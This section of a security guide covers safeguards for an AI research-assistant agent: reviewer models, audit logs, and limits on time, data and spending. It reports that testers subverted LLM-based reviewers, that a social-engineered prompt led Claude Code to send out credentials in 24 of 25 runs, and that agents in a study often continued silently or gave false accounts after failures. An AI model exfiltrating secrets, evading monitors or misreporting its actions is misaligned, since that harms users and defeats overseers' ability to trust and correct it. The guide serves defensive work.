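That NVIDIA's testers got past reviewers built on language models doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's low error rates, because the two tested different things. Anthropic used two sets of dangerous actions, one of an agent's own overreach and one of artificial examples of data theft, while NVIDIA's team could keep attacking one system until something worked. NVIDIA gives no success rates, so its finding shows that such reviewers can fail but doesn't show how often they do.

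A reviewer that never receives web text is harder for a hostile page to influence, but it must read the user's messages to know what the user wants. A malicious user can still address it directly, and so can an outsider who deceives a user. In an exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt, and Claude sent out credentials in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic notes that a reviewer that relies on the user's intent has nothing unusual to detect in such a case.

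NVIDIA's advice to use recent models applies particularly to reviewer models, but someone with enough time and expertise can still subvert nearly all of them. For the research assistant, a second model is a reasonable extra check on code that runs in a sandbox, but having that check is a poor reason to run the code under the server account instead.

### Logs and limits

Logs and limits take effect once an action is under way or finished. Logs help the company detect harm and reconstruct what happened, and limits slow the harm. Neither reverses it, which is why OWASP classes logging and rate limiting as ways to reduce damage rather than prevent it. In Zhong and colleagues' study, 40% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks whose recoverability was known involved at least some permanent loss.

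A company investigating an agent's failure needs logs that don't come from the model, because it can't rely on the agent's own account. In the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted, it continued as if nothing had happened in 68% and gave a false account in 11%, though public reports probably over-represent such striking failures. Only 20% of the developers in Wu, Wermke and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited agent actions.

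The research assistant should record at least these events:

| Event | What to record | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| A new question | The employee, the time, the model version and the available tools | Who was affected, and under which settings? |
| A search or page fetch | The full address, any redirects and a copy of the returned text | Did a page contain hostile instructions? |
| A call to `python_repl` | The complete code, its output and the interpreter session | What did the model ask for, and could earlier variables have mattered? |
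| Effects of the code | Files read or changed, programs started and connections attempted, including blocked ones | What did the code do? |
| An approval or a block | What the reviewer received, the decision and the reason | Did the reviewer have enough information? |
| A change to permissions | The old setting, the new one and who changed it | When did the agent gain this access? |

The sandbox and the network proxy should record the code's effects, because hostile code could print a false account of itself. The log has to be stored where the agent can't write, or the code could delete it. A complete record of system calls is too long for most people to read. In Caper's tests, the median raw record for a command was 62.5 kilobytes, while the report of its important effects was 0.9 kilobytes. Caper also records only the type of any secret it detects, such as a private key, so that the secret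 can't be stolen from the report.

A narrow task makes unusual events easier to notice. Code that calculates Norrvik's growth doesn't need to contact another computer, so even one attempted connection should alert somebody. The same alert would be nearly useless for a coding agent, which makes many legitimate connections.

Theft through a permitted route is harder to detect because, as Anthropic warns, the log may contain only a successful, authorised request. Strong isolation can also hide activity from a company's usual security software. When business customers asked why their tools couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, Anthropic responded by letting administrators export event logs afterwards, which it admits is not the same as live monitoring.

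Limits give people time to respond to an alert. Because one REPL call can contain a loop, the limits should cover running time, memory, requests to outside sites and data sent, as well as the number of calls. If the proxy lets out at most r megabytes a minute and someone stops the agent after t minutes, the loss is at most r × t megabytes. At one megabyte a minute, a half-hour delay could leak 30 megabytes. A 10-gigabyte customer database would take about a week to send at that rate, but a stolen key is small enough to be sent in the first second.

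Spending limits mainly stop runaway loops and large bills. Ji and colleagues capped each test run at $5 and 600 seconds. Their 127 completed sessions cost $16.09 in total, or about 13 cents each, so the $5 cap was about 40 times the average cost. A limit that loose wouldn't stop an agent from deleting a folder, which takes one cheap call. The company should also set a spending limit with the model provider, because a thief could use the company's key from another computer, where the agent program's limit doesn't apply.
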